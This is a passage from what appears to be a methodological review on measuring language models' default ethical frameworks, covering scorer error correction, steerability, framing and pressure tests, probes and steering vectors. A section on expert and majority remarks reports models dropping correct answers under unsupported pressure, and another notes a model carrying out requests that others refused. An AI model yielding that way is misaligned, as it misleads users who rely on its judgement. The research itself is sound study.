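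The equation implies that the detection rate can't be higher than the sensitivity, as long as the scorer flags complying answers more often than others. When Huang and colleagues told Llama to reason only as a contractarian, the scorer put contractarianism first in 97.3% of Llama's steps. The scorer's sensitivity to contractarianism in Llama's instructed answers must therefore have been at least 97.3%.

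The other two models scored lower, with GPT-5 at 78.3% and Qwen at 69.4%. If the scorer was equally accurate for all three models, GPT-5 and Qwen did depart from contractarianism. But the scorer also gave about 20 points each to contractualism and utilitarianism in these two models' answers, which could mean either that the models blended the three theories or that the scorer confused them.

To separate the model's compliance rate from the scorer's sensitivity, the tester could ask specialists to write contractualist answers. All of these answers would be contractualist by design, so the share that the scorer detected would be its sensitivity to the specialists' writing. Answers that specialists wrote from other frameworks would likewise give its specificity.

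### Correcting the default share

The same equation applies to the neutral run. Let θ be the true share of neutral answers that use care ethics, and *q* the share that the scorer flags. Then *q* = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model scorers, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled answers.

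The tester has *q* = 0.08. The scorer flagged 92 of the 100 instructed answers, so if all 100 used care ethics, its sensitivity on those answers was 0.92. With a specificity of 0.97, the true default share is then 0.05/0.89, or about 6%. This is lower than 8% because nearly 3 of the 8 flagged default answers are probably false alarms.

If the scorer detects only 40% of the care reasoning in neutral answers, the true share would be 0.05/0.37, or about 14%. The scorer would then detect 5 or 6 care-ethics answers and miss about 8.

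The table shows the corrected share for other values, with 8 answers flagged in each case.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.92 | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.97 | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Specificity matters a great deal when a framework is rare. At a specificity of 0.92, false alarms alone could account for all 8 flagged answers. If it were lower, the formula would give a negative share, which would mean that at least one of the figures is wrong or that chance has distorted them.

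*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction only works if the scorer does better than guessing. The denominator is Youden's *J*, a measure of the scorer's quality that is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses. When *J* is small, a slight error in the numerator becomes a large error in the result.

The formula also can't help much when the scorer flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked automated transactions for faults and recognized only about a fifth of the fault patterns. The model flagged nothing on one set, but the paper argues that a near-zero rate from such a scorer is almost no evidence about the true rate.

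Huang and colleagues found 621 trajectories in which one framework led from start to finish, and contractarianism was the leader in none of them. They considered three explanations: the models couldn't reason as contractarians, the scorer couldn't recognize contractarian reasoning, or the models preferred other frameworks. Because the models produced contractarian reasoning when instructed to, and the scorer detected it, they concluded that its absence among the leaders reflects a preference. The instructed run makes it unlikely that the models can't produce this reasoning at all or that the scorer can't detect it at all. But the scorer might still recognize contractarianism when a whole answer revolves around it and miss it in other answers.

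### Accuracy on instructed answers may not transfer

Scorers are probably less sensitive to a framework in neutral answers than in instructed ones. A model told to answer as a care ethicist will often begin with something like "From the perspective of care ethics" and then discuss relationships and needs until the end. In a neutral answer, the same model might write, "She's terrified, so don't let her walk into that office alone." That sentence also responds to a particular person's need, but a scorer could easily mistake it for a practical tip attached to an argument about patient safety.

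Instructed answers were more clear-cut than neutral ones in Huang and colleagues' scores. When they told models to use a given framework, it averaged 49 to 77 points, depending on the framework. In the neutral run, the leading framework averaged 36. A scorer that does well when one framework has 77 points may do much worse when the strongest has 36 and the others have nearly as many.

Specificity could fall too. An instructed utilitarian's answer is unlikely to look like care ethics, but a neutral answer may mention everyone's feelings before deciding on other grounds. Huang and colleagues print a neutral answer by Llama about rushing to keep up with a friend. The scorer gave contractarianism 50 points for a step where Llama suggests that a sense of competition seems to be behind the rushing. This looks like a false alarm, because the printed step mentions no rules that self-interested people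 might agree to.

A scorer's accuracy can vary considerably within one task. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to the same biology questions. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, which is close to guessing. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models reversed the result, so that the better model appeared, with high confidence, to be worse. Fiedler used questions with correct answers rather than moral dilemmas, but a tester who applies the sensitivity measured on instructed answers to neutral ones similarly assumes that it is the same for both.

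Researchers sometimes have to assume that a classifier is equally accurate on cases where nobody has checked it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier and the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. People had checked the classifier only on pairs that included at least one AI reviewer, and the researchers assumed that it was equally accurate on pairs of human reviewers. They call this assumption plausible but untested, and the same is true of using 0.92 for the neutral answers about the nurse.

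The sensitivity of 0.40 is only an illustration, and scoring errors would have to be far worse to explain the tester's whole gap. For care ethics to be as common in the neutral answers as in the instructed ones, at 92%, the scorer would have to detect it in only about 8% of the neutral answers that use it, which would make the scorer nearly useless. Scoring errors could much more easily explain a smaller gap, such as 30 detections against 60, since a scorer that was half as sensitive to neutral text could produce all of it.

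### Checking the scorer

The most direct check is for people to read the neutral answers, including those the scorer didn't flag. The 92 unflagged answers should contain about half a missed case on average if the sensitivity is 0.92, and about 8 if it is 0.40. Rereading only the 8 flagged answers would reveal false alarms but none of the misses. The readers shouldn't know which prompt produced an answer, and at least two people should read each one, because people often disagree about moral reasons.

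When a framework is rare, estimating the scorer's sensitivity takes many labelled answers. If 14% of neutral answers use care ethics, the tester needs about 360 of them to find 50 examples, and even 50 would give only a rough estimate. The tester can also start from the share that people found in a random sample of neutral answers and adjust it using the scorer's results. If people found care ethics in 13% of the sample, and the scorer flagged 7% of the sample but 8% of all the answers, one method would add some fraction of the 1-point difference to the 13%. In Fiedler's simulations, a method of this kind was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the scorer was poor.

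Masking takes less work. The tester replaces "care ethics", "care ethicist" and names such as Noddings with a neutral placeholder, then scores the instructed answers again. If the detection rate fell from 92% to 60%, the scorer had been relying on the names. Using 0.60 as the sensitivity would put the true default share at about 9%. Words such as "needs" and "relationships" should stay in the text, because removing them would also remove the reasoning. Even masked answers will probably be easier to classify than neutral ones, since they still apply a single framework throughout.

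The tester can also write answers designed to fool the scorer. One might read, "Care ethics would tell her to think of her colleague, but what matters is how many patients this could hurt." A scorer that labels this as care ethics is responding to the name, so its rubric should give more credit for applying a framework than for naming it. For the opposite test, a specialist writes answers that apply care ethics in everyday language, without the theory's terms. A scorer that recognizes most of these is more likely to recognize care ethics in neutral answers.

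Scorers shouldn't see anything that reveals the expected result, including the instruction. For example, Huang and colleagues measured how consistently a model keeps to one framework, and their measure correlated at 0.96 with a language model's ratings of how coherent the reasoning was. But the prompt had given the rating model the framework labels and told it to give low ratings to reasoning that switched, so they don't count the correlation as independent support. Human readers, who didn't see the labels, gave consistent and switching reasoning the same average rating. The readers may not have noticed the switches, or the rating scale may have been too crude to register them.

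Using scorers from several model families should reduce the risk that a model favours its own style. Samway and colleagues ran this risk by using a Gemini model to score a set of models that included Google's. But agreement between scorers from different companies is weak evidence of accuracy. When Machidon and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 choose principles for everyday wrongs, the three models' choices overlapped by 0.69. The average overlap between models and people was only 0.35, though that figure also covers some smaller models. Three models could therefore agree on a framework that human readers wouldn't choose. Agreement with people has to be tested separately, and it can be modest. The scorer that Kierans and colleagues used for reconstructed arguments had a kappa of about 0.52 with human graders, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and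 1 is perfect agreement.

Finally, the scorer needs an "unclear" label and has to use it when an answer fits no framework clearly. In Huang and colleagues' pilot study, GPT-4o-mini could answer "none" but did so for only 12 of the 1,799 texts. They take this as a sign that the models' reasoning nearly always fits a recognizable framework. It could equally mean that the scorer seldom answers "none" even when the framework is in doubt, since the leading framework in the main study usually had only about a third of the points. The tester could include some answers that recommend an action without giving a moral reason and check whether the scorer labels them unclear. If it then labelled 10 of the 100 neutral answers unclear and still flagged 8 as care ethics, she could report that 8% to 18% used care ethics, before correcting for the scorer's other errors.

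## How firmly the default holds against instructions, rewording and pressure

If the model used care ethics in only 8 neutral answers because it prefers other frameworks, renaming the medicine shouldn't change that number, though making the colleague the nurse's sister reasonably might.

### What would make a default a preference

The table lists four signs of a preference and how the tester could look for each.

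| Sign | Check in the nurse's case | Result that would count against a preference |
|---|---|---|
| It persists when irrelevant details change | Rename the medicine, or ask whether she should keep quiet instead of whether she should report it | Care ethics rises from 8 answers to 40 |
| It responds to morally relevant changes | Make the overdose nearly fatal, or make the colleague her sister | The model gives the same reasons whatever the facts |
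| It carries over to other settings | Compare a questionnaire about ethics, advice to the nurse, and what the model does when it manages the ward's records itself | The model endorses one framework on the questionnaire and uses another in its advice |
| It returns when an instruction ends | Request ten answers from a care ethicist, withdraw the instruction and pose a new dilemma | The model carries on as a care ethicist |

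The second row is compatible with a preference being stable, because a stable preference can still lead to different reasons when the facts change. If a model appealed to the safety of future patients even in a story where the ward closes for good tomorrow, it would be repeating a formula instead of selecting a reason that fits the story.

The tester has to run the last check within one conversation, because a new one normally starts without the old instruction and the default would return automatically. Even then, the default's failure to return is ambiguous, because the ten earlier answers are still in the model's context and may act as examples. She could run the check in both directions. If the model soon dropped care ethics after she withdrew that instruction, but kept reasoning as a utilitarian after she withdrew a utilitarian one, the default would be having some effect on its answers.

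Following an instruction doesn't count against a preference, because developers train assistants to do as users ask. The 92 instructed answers are therefore compatible with a strong preference for utilitarianism, a weak one or none. Resisting an instruction doesn't prove that a model prefers a framework either, since the resistance could come from the same harm avoidance that stopped the models in *CORDA* from pushing the stranger.

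### Default and instructed runs on the same cases

Philosophy Bench (2026), by Benedict Brady, tests models on 100 everyday scenarios in which duty and good outcomes conflict. In one, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge by majority vote whether each response is more consequentialist or more deontological.

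According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, recent Claude models were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would have violated a deontological principle. Claude differed most from the other models on honesty, where it tended to refuse a task rather than deceive anyone. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and carried out requests that other models refused, with little reflection on whether they were right.

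That description makes "consequentialist" a doubtful label for Grok. A model that hands over the customer data because the vice-president asked for it isn't weighing outcomes. In scenarios like these two, obedience and consequentialism lead to the same action, so only the model's rationale could show which one produced it. OpenAI's GPT-5 models raise the same problem, since they mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted.

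Brady also used system prompts to push the models towards each theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, but it also refused more often after any kind of moral prompt, so part of its shift may have been general caution. In all the model families, deontological prompts made the models much more sceptical of arguments that the end justifies the means. Consequentialist prompts had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. This difference may mean that the models favour deontology, but a prompt that stresses duty also encourages refusal, which safety training has already made easy.

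In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) covered more theories but used only trolley problems. They gave 14 models 27 scenarios, some of them absurd, under a default prompt and nine moral framings. Each model had to answer yes or no to pulling the lever and then explain its answer.

| Framing | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
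| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness | 67% | 6% |
| Default | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

The deontological framing lowered the rate of pulling by only 3 points. The models may already have been reasoning as deontologists, or the instruction may often have failed to change the decision. The mismatches support the second possibility in at least some cases, where the framework changed the models' explanation but not their decision. Each framing produced 378 answers, so 14% is about 53 contradictions, compared with about 30 for the default. Ding and colleagues write that the deontological rules often forbade harming innocents, but that the models' decisions switched to weighing outcomes when the stakes were high.

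The overall rates don't show which theory a model used, because pulling the lever isn't always what a utilitarian would choose or a deontologist would reject. In one scenario, pulling it saves five people but destroys the *Mona Lisa*, and a Kantian would presumably pull it too. Individual cases are more informative. Under the family-loyalty framing, models chose to save a best friend rather than five strangers 81% of the time, compared with 13% under the fairness framing. So an instruction can change verdicts a great deal when it bears directly on the case.

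Every prompt told the model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer without evasion, so the 66% doesn't reflect an entirely neutral default.

### A steerability index

To compare how far instructions move different models, a tester could use a simple index. If *n* is the share of neutral answers that use a framework and *i* is the share of instructed answers that do, then

$$S = \frac{i-n}{1-n}$$

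The denominator is the largest possible rise in the share, so *S* is the fraction of that rise that the instruction produced. *S* is 0 if the instruction doesn't change the share and 1 if every instructed answer uses the framework. For care ethics in the nurse example, *S* is (0.92 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 0.91.

Suppose an instruction to reason as a utilitarian raises one model's utilitarian share from 0.70 to 0.85, and another's from 0.10 to 0.55. The index is the same for both:

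$$\frac{0.85-0.70}{1-0.70}=\frac{0.15}{0.30}=0.5 \qquad \frac{0.55-0.10}{1-0.10}=\frac{0.45}{0.90}=0.5$$

The instruction added 15 utilitarian answers per hundred in the first model and 45 in the second, three times as many. But the second model still failed to comply 45 times in a hundred, compared with 15 for the first. The first model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants utilitarian advice, and the second is more useful for studying how much instructions can change a model's answers.

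The index also measures only net change. A rise from 0.70 to 0.85 could mean that 15 answers in 100 switched to utilitarianism, or that 25 switched to it and 10 switched away. When the default share is high, small changes in the share produce large index values. A rise from 0.96 to 0.98 also gives 0.5, and a fall from 0.96 to 0.90 gives −1.5. Scoring errors also affect the index. If a scorer missed a tenth of utilitarian answers and never mislabeled other answers as utilitarian, a model that went from 10% utilitarian to 100% would get an index of 0.89 instead of 1.

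So the tester should always report *n* and *i* alongside *S*, and calculate *S* separately for each framework. This would help interpret the asymmetry in Philosophy Bench. The Decoder reports that deontological prompts had the stronger effect but doesn't give the shares before and after prompting, and a prompt can have a weak effect because the share had little room to change. Inability would also lower *S*, so a low value isn't a measure of preference.

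### Turning "should" into "should not"

A model's opinion of an action shouldn't depend on whether the prompt proposes taking it or avoiding it. Elkins and Chun tested this with 16 models and 14 dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026). In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or with "He should not rob the store". Two longer versions also mentioned the goal, such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store".

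The researchers counted agreement with "should" or disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. The table gives the share of endorsements.

| Models | "Should" | "Should not" | "Should not (goal) if it means (action)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 77% | 100% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 57% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 44% |

The small models agreed that people "should" commit robbery and similar acts in 24% of cases and that they "should not" in about 23%, so they mostly disagreed with whatever they read. The 77% figure comes from counting disagreement with "should not" as support for the act, so it doesn't show that the models favoured such acts.

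Human coding of 198 responses confirmed that the count overstated endorsement. Of 102 responses counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the model opposed the action. After adjustment using the human codes, endorsement across all the models was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the longer negative version. The wording still affected endorsement, but much less than the small models' figures suggest.

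Rejecting both statements is consistent if the action is treated as permissible but not required. The coders found only one response of that kind. The reasoning contradicted the stated decision in 13% of responses overall and in 32% of those from the small models. The format may partly explain this, since it required the decision to come before the reasons.

Elkins and Chun also calculated each model's largest swing in endorsement across the four wordings, which was 0.18 for GPT-5.1, 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Grok 4.1 it was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. These figures use the generous count, so they are upper limits. They also include the two wordings that mention the goal, which change the emphasis as well as adding a "not". Random variation is a poor explanation for the swings, because they didn't shrink when the researchers removed randomness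 from the models' answers.

A single yes-or-no wording is a poor basis for claims about preference, given these results and GPT-4o's jump from 14% to 99% when the lever question asked about permissibility. The results don't show that the models' frameworks changed, since a model could keep the same framework but misread "not". The tester could ask for reasons under both "She should report it" and "She should not report it", then compare the frameworks as well as the verdicts.

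### Pressure from experts and majorities

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, added remarks such as "most experts would choose B" to two-option questions. The remarks cited the opinion of either experts or a majority, without giving an argument or instructing the model to choose that answer. Some supported the answer that the question's source treated as correct, and others supported the alternative. The study compared factual questions with moral ones from ETHICS, a standard collection, and gathered 972,000 responses from nine models.

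Under strong pressure on factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when the remark was helpful and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers when it was misleading. The ratio of the first rate to the second averaged 1.58 across models, so the models were somewhat selective. On moral questions the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, with an average ratio of 1.04. Kim and Flanigan call this similar response to helpful and misleading remarks "directional blindness".

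The moral results don't fully support the term. Before any pressure, the models gave the supposedly correct moral answer 50.3% of the time, about what they would get by guessing between two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, "helpful" and "misleading" remarks both amount to disagreement with the model, so their rates should be similar. Even GPT-4o got only 48.6% right, which may indicate a problem with how the researchers converted the questions to two options.

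The size of the effect is more relevant to preference, because it doesn't depend on which answers were correct. On average, the models changed more than a third of their moral answers without being given a reason. Even when a model had given its first answer a probability above 0.9, misleading remarks changed 41.2% of its moral answers and 19.3% of its factual ones.

Individual models differed widely from the average, though. Misleading remarks changed 10.4% of Llama 3.1 70B's correct moral answers and 13.1% of GPT-4o's, but 68.2% of GPT-4o-mini's. Neither "firm" nor "flimsy" therefore describes the moral defaults of every model tested. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

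Deferring to experts can also be reasonable. A nurse unsure about reporting an error might well change her mind on learning that most medical ethicists favoured reporting it. But a disposition that a bare remark can overturn is weak at best. The models yielded more to both kinds of remark when asked to reason first, and less when told to judge independently.

The questions in this study had no framework labels. To extend the test to frameworks, the tester could add "Most ethicists would put the relationship with her colleague first" to the nurse's story. She should also test a version that attributes the opposite view to the ethicists. If care ethics rose to 50 answers in the first version and fell to 2 in the second, the default of 8 would be weak evidence of what the model favours.

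### Details that ought to matter

Other changes to a story give a reason for a different answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would bring some benefit. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then spelled out the benefit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into family members. Each of the 22 models answered every version 60 times, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so the effects of wording largely averaged out.

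In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. The models that were strictest at first shifted about as much as the others, so a default that strongly favors one side isn't necessarily firm. Llama 3.2's attitude to risk also showed this.

These shifts don't count against a preference the way a flip caused by "not" does, and they could even help identify the framework. Turning the hostages into the decision-maker's family gives a care ethicist a new reason to save them, but an act utilitarian counts strangers and relatives equally. Spelling out the benefits also shouldn't change the answer of an act utilitarian who had already considered them, because the outcome is the same.

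On average, the models responded most to the spelled-out benefits. This suggests that outcomes affect their judgments, but that they don't reliably consider outcomes the story leaves implicit. No strict framework predicts that combination, but it fits a model that uses whatever considerations the prompt makes prominent.

People's answers shifted in much the same way, though the relative sizes of the effects differed. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the family version raised rule-breaking by 12 points, the vivid version by 10.5 and the version that spelled out the benefits by 8. If people can have moral preferences despite shifts of this size, models can too.

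### Consistency without better judgement

Many researchers reverse the order of the options to check whether a moral answer is settled. *Consistency Is Not Validity* shows that passing this check can mean little. In that study, researchers trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by having it compare its own arguments in pairs and rewarding the ones it judged better.

On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the options changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's 6.6% of the time. The trained model also gave more direct advice. But when users' personal conflicts were told from each side, it still sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

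The results from the tests that didn't involve option order suggest that the trained model had become quicker to reach a verdict within whatever story the user told. A tester who checked only the order of options would have concluded that training had given it firmer moral views. Training wasn't necessary to make verdicts consistent when the options were reordered. With four worked examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

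The experiment used one small model and trained each version only once, so the sizes of these changes may not generalize. It still shows that a model's answers must stay stable across several irrelevant details before that stability supports a claim of preference. In the nurse's case, the tester could have the frightened colleague tell the story instead. If the model then recommended keeping quiet with equal confidence, its neutral answers would partly reflect who was asking.

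### From questionnaires to advice and action

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined whether three psychological questionnaires validated for people, on sexism, racism and morality, predict what models do. The morality questionnaire measures support for the five moral foundations that Neuman and colleagues had models rank. For each foundation, the researchers also asked 17 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as "Should I report my colleague's underperformance to my manager?", and had GPT-4o score whether the advice upheld that foundation.

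Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the questionnaire items. Reversing the answer scale reduced consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

Scores on the three tests correlated weakly at best with the models' behaviour, and the correlation was negative for sexism and racism. One likely reason is that direct questions about a sensitive subject trigger caution learned in training, while requests for advice or a reference letter don't.

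These correlations measure only whether models that score higher for a value on a questionnaire also uphold that value more in their advice. If nearly all models valued care highly, their ranking would depend on small differences, and the correlation could be near zero even though the questionnaire described each model fairly well. The tester still couldn't use the questionnaire to tell which model was more likely to put care first.

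MINT Lab's review describes a 2024 study that compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's questionnaire answers with their judgements of concrete cases. A model's general values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in its judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Jung and colleagues appear to cite the same study as evidence of reasonable validity and low reliability, which is nearly the opposite, so the figures need checking against the original.

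A default framework is best measured in the setting where people will rely on it, because results may change again when models move from judging to acting. GPT-5.5 leaned furthest towards deontology when models labelled their own answers in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*. In Philosophy Bench, which tested whether models would carry out requests, Claude models were the most deontological. The model versions, cases and scoring all differed, so this only hints that rankings don't transfer. A proper test would run the same models on the same cases, once as advisers and once as agents who must act.

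### A weak preference or a habit

The first reason to call defaults weak preferences is that they are consistent. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the stranger, however Himmelreich phrased the question. Most of the models Sauter and Schirmer tested usually followed the rules across several question forms, and adding a morally relevant detail changed their answers only modestly. Claude and Grok also responded very differently to the same requests in Philosophy Bench, so whatever produces a default must differ between developers' models.

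But habits are regular too. A habit would also explain why Ding and colleagues' models justified their decisions in deontological terms but made the same decisions as before, and why outcomes influenced decisions more once the story stated them.

Some findings support the view that defaults are only prompt-dependent habits. The word "not" caused swings in answers, one unsupported remark changed some answers, and questionnaires didn't predict advice. But it may be too strict to rule out a preference on these grounds, because people's moral judgements also shift with vivid descriptions and family ties, and their questionnaire answers predict only part of what they decide. The largest swings also came from small models and from formats that forced a choice before any reasoning, which are poor conditions for expressing a preference.

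For now, the preference reading fits models' verdicts better than their frameworks. Nearly all the stability in these studies is in what models recommend. Where researchers tracked the reasons, models changed their framework labels more often than their verdicts, and Huang and colleagues found that the leading framework usually changed within a single answer. A model could firmly oppose pushing the stranger without consistently favouring any theory about why it is wrong.

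The tester could separate the two readings more directly by offering the model care ethics without recommending it. She could have specialists write two answers to each of her 100 dilemmas, one using care ethics and one utilitarian, with the same verdict and length and no theoretical terms. The model would choose which answer to send to the person asking, and she would reverse the order half the time. If it chose the utilitarian answer in about 90 of the 100 dilemmas, regardless of order, the low default would look like a choice against care ethics. If it chose each about equally often, the default of 8 would more likely reflect what the model habitually writes when it isn't shown an alternative.

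## Evidence from inside the model and from its training

When the model leaves care ethics out of a neutral answer, readers can't tell from the text whether it processed the colleague's needs but didn't use them, or never processed them. Researchers with access to the model's internal computations can look for signs of care ethics there. They can also alter those computations to see whether care ethics then appears in its answers.

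### Probes and steering vectors

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next word. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something about the text from these numbers. The tester could train one to distinguish stories in which somebody depends on the person deciding from stories in which nobody does. If the probe then detected dependence as the model processed the nurse's story, but the answer didn't mention it, the model's failure to detect it would be a less likely explanation for the 8. That explanation would still be possible, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

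A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes. To make one for care ethics, a tester could run the same stories with and without the instruction "Answer as a care ethicist", average the difference in activations, and then add that average under the neutral prompt. If the answers turned to needs and relationships, the model would be using care ethics without being instructed to. That would be evidence of a framework that the model has but doesn't use by default, provided that the vector carries care ethics and not something else that comes with the instruction.

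### Probes that may have learned the question format

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from the ETHICS benchmark. ETHICS has separate question sets for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and everyday morality. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best probes predicted the official answers to 95% of the virtue questions and 84% of the utilitarianism questions.

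The prompts never named a framework because the aim was to find out what the model represents unprompted, and a name would instead test whether it can follow an instruction. Naming a framework would also confound comparisons between probes, since a deontology probe's failure on utilitarian questions might show only that the model had followed the label. The model may also match keywords to the name.

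These are good reasons to keep names out of a neutral run, but they don't apply to an instructed run, which tests what a model does when given a name.

The prompts left out the names but still differed in form. The utilitarian ones presented two situations and asked which was preferable, while the virtue ones paired a behaviour with a trait and asked whether the behaviour reflected the trait. This difference complicates the paper's main result, that a probe trained on one framework often fails on another. In Llama 3.3 70B, a deontology probe got 67% of the virtue questions right, and an everyday-morality probe got 51% of the justice questions right, which is about chance. The paper infers that models don't reduce ethics to a single scale from bad to good, but a probe could also fail because the second set of questions has a different form.

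The study also asked whether disagreement between probes goes with unstable answers. It defined conflict as

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

where $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes give to a positive answer, and $c$ is each probe's confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.64. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give zero, because the second probe has no view. Three models then answered high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios ten times each, and their choices varied more when conflict was high (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36). Hard scenarios could produce both the conflict and the variation, though, and the study did not control for difficulty.

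In later checks, the researchers reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, and the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its moral answers more accurate. The probes had evidently learned something about the benchmark's templates, so this study gives little support to the idea that models represent frameworks they don't use.

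### Testing a vector against its rival

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, asked whether a steering vector built for one ethical framework produces reasoning in that framework or ethical reasoning in general. Most steering studies compare a vector with no steering or with a random vector. These comparisons can't distinguish the two possibilities, because a vector that made a model use every ethical framework at once would also outperform both baselines.

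The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, with dilemmas from *MoReBench* and MoralChoice, a collection of two-option scenarios. The models answered each dilemma under three types of instruction. The neutral instruction asked only for a decision and brief reasons. The named instruction asked for Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, and the defined instruction added the *MoReBench* definition of the requested framework.

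To build the vectors, Xu and Sun recorded activations at layer 20 of 32 under the neutral and defined instructions. They did this for two frameworks, two sources of dilemmas, two samples from each source, and two positions of the instruction (before or after the situation). They turned the differences in activations into vectors using three methods, which made 48 vectors per model. They then added each vector to the activations while the model answered new situations under the neutral instruction.

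The language model Qwen3.5 27B scored every answer for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the moral standard the answer used, for applying that standard to the situation, and for how well the standard supported the conclusion. The framework score is the total divided by six. An answer that only named a theory earned no points for application, and the scorer followed this rule in trial runs.

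The main measure, specificity, compares the two vectors on the same score. For the Kantian score it is

$$\text{Spec}(K) = Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)$$

where $Y_K(v_K)$ is the Kantian score with the Kantian vector and $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score with the utilitarian one. Suppose the Kantian vector raised the Kantian score from 0.50 to 0.60. That looks like success, but if the utilitarian vector raised it to 0.59, the specificity is only 0.01. Xu and Sun averaged this figure with its utilitarian counterpart and set the smallest useful effect at 1/12, or about 0.083, which is half a rubric point.

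The table shows averages over 32 new situations. The steering column shows results for one of the three methods, at the larger of two strengths.

| Model | Naming the framework | Naming and defining it | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.021 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The instructions separated the frameworks almost completely, while the vectors barely separated them. The first two columns also show that small models are capable of arguing as Kantians or utilitarians when given only the framework's name, at least by this scorer's standards.

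In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's neutral answer recommended following the policy because it was fair and because false evidence could harm an innocent student. That answer scored 0.83 on both frameworks. When told to reason as a Kantian, the model wrote about universal laws and treating people as means, and its scores became 1.00 and 0.00. With either vector, it repeated its neutral answer almost word for word, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

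A different scorer might have given OLMo's neutral answer a lower Kantian score. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored some of the answers and agreed only weakly with Qwen about how Kantian they were (correlations of 0.22 to 0.34), though its scores led to the same conclusion about each instruction and vector it checked. The two vectors can also be compared without relying on a scorer. At the larger strength, they produced identical text in 5% of matched pairs in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way.

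### A request to use some framework

The reason lies in how the vectors were made. An instruction to reason as a Kantian differs from a neutral one in two respects: it asks for a framework, and it says which. Any pair of vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that separates them:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

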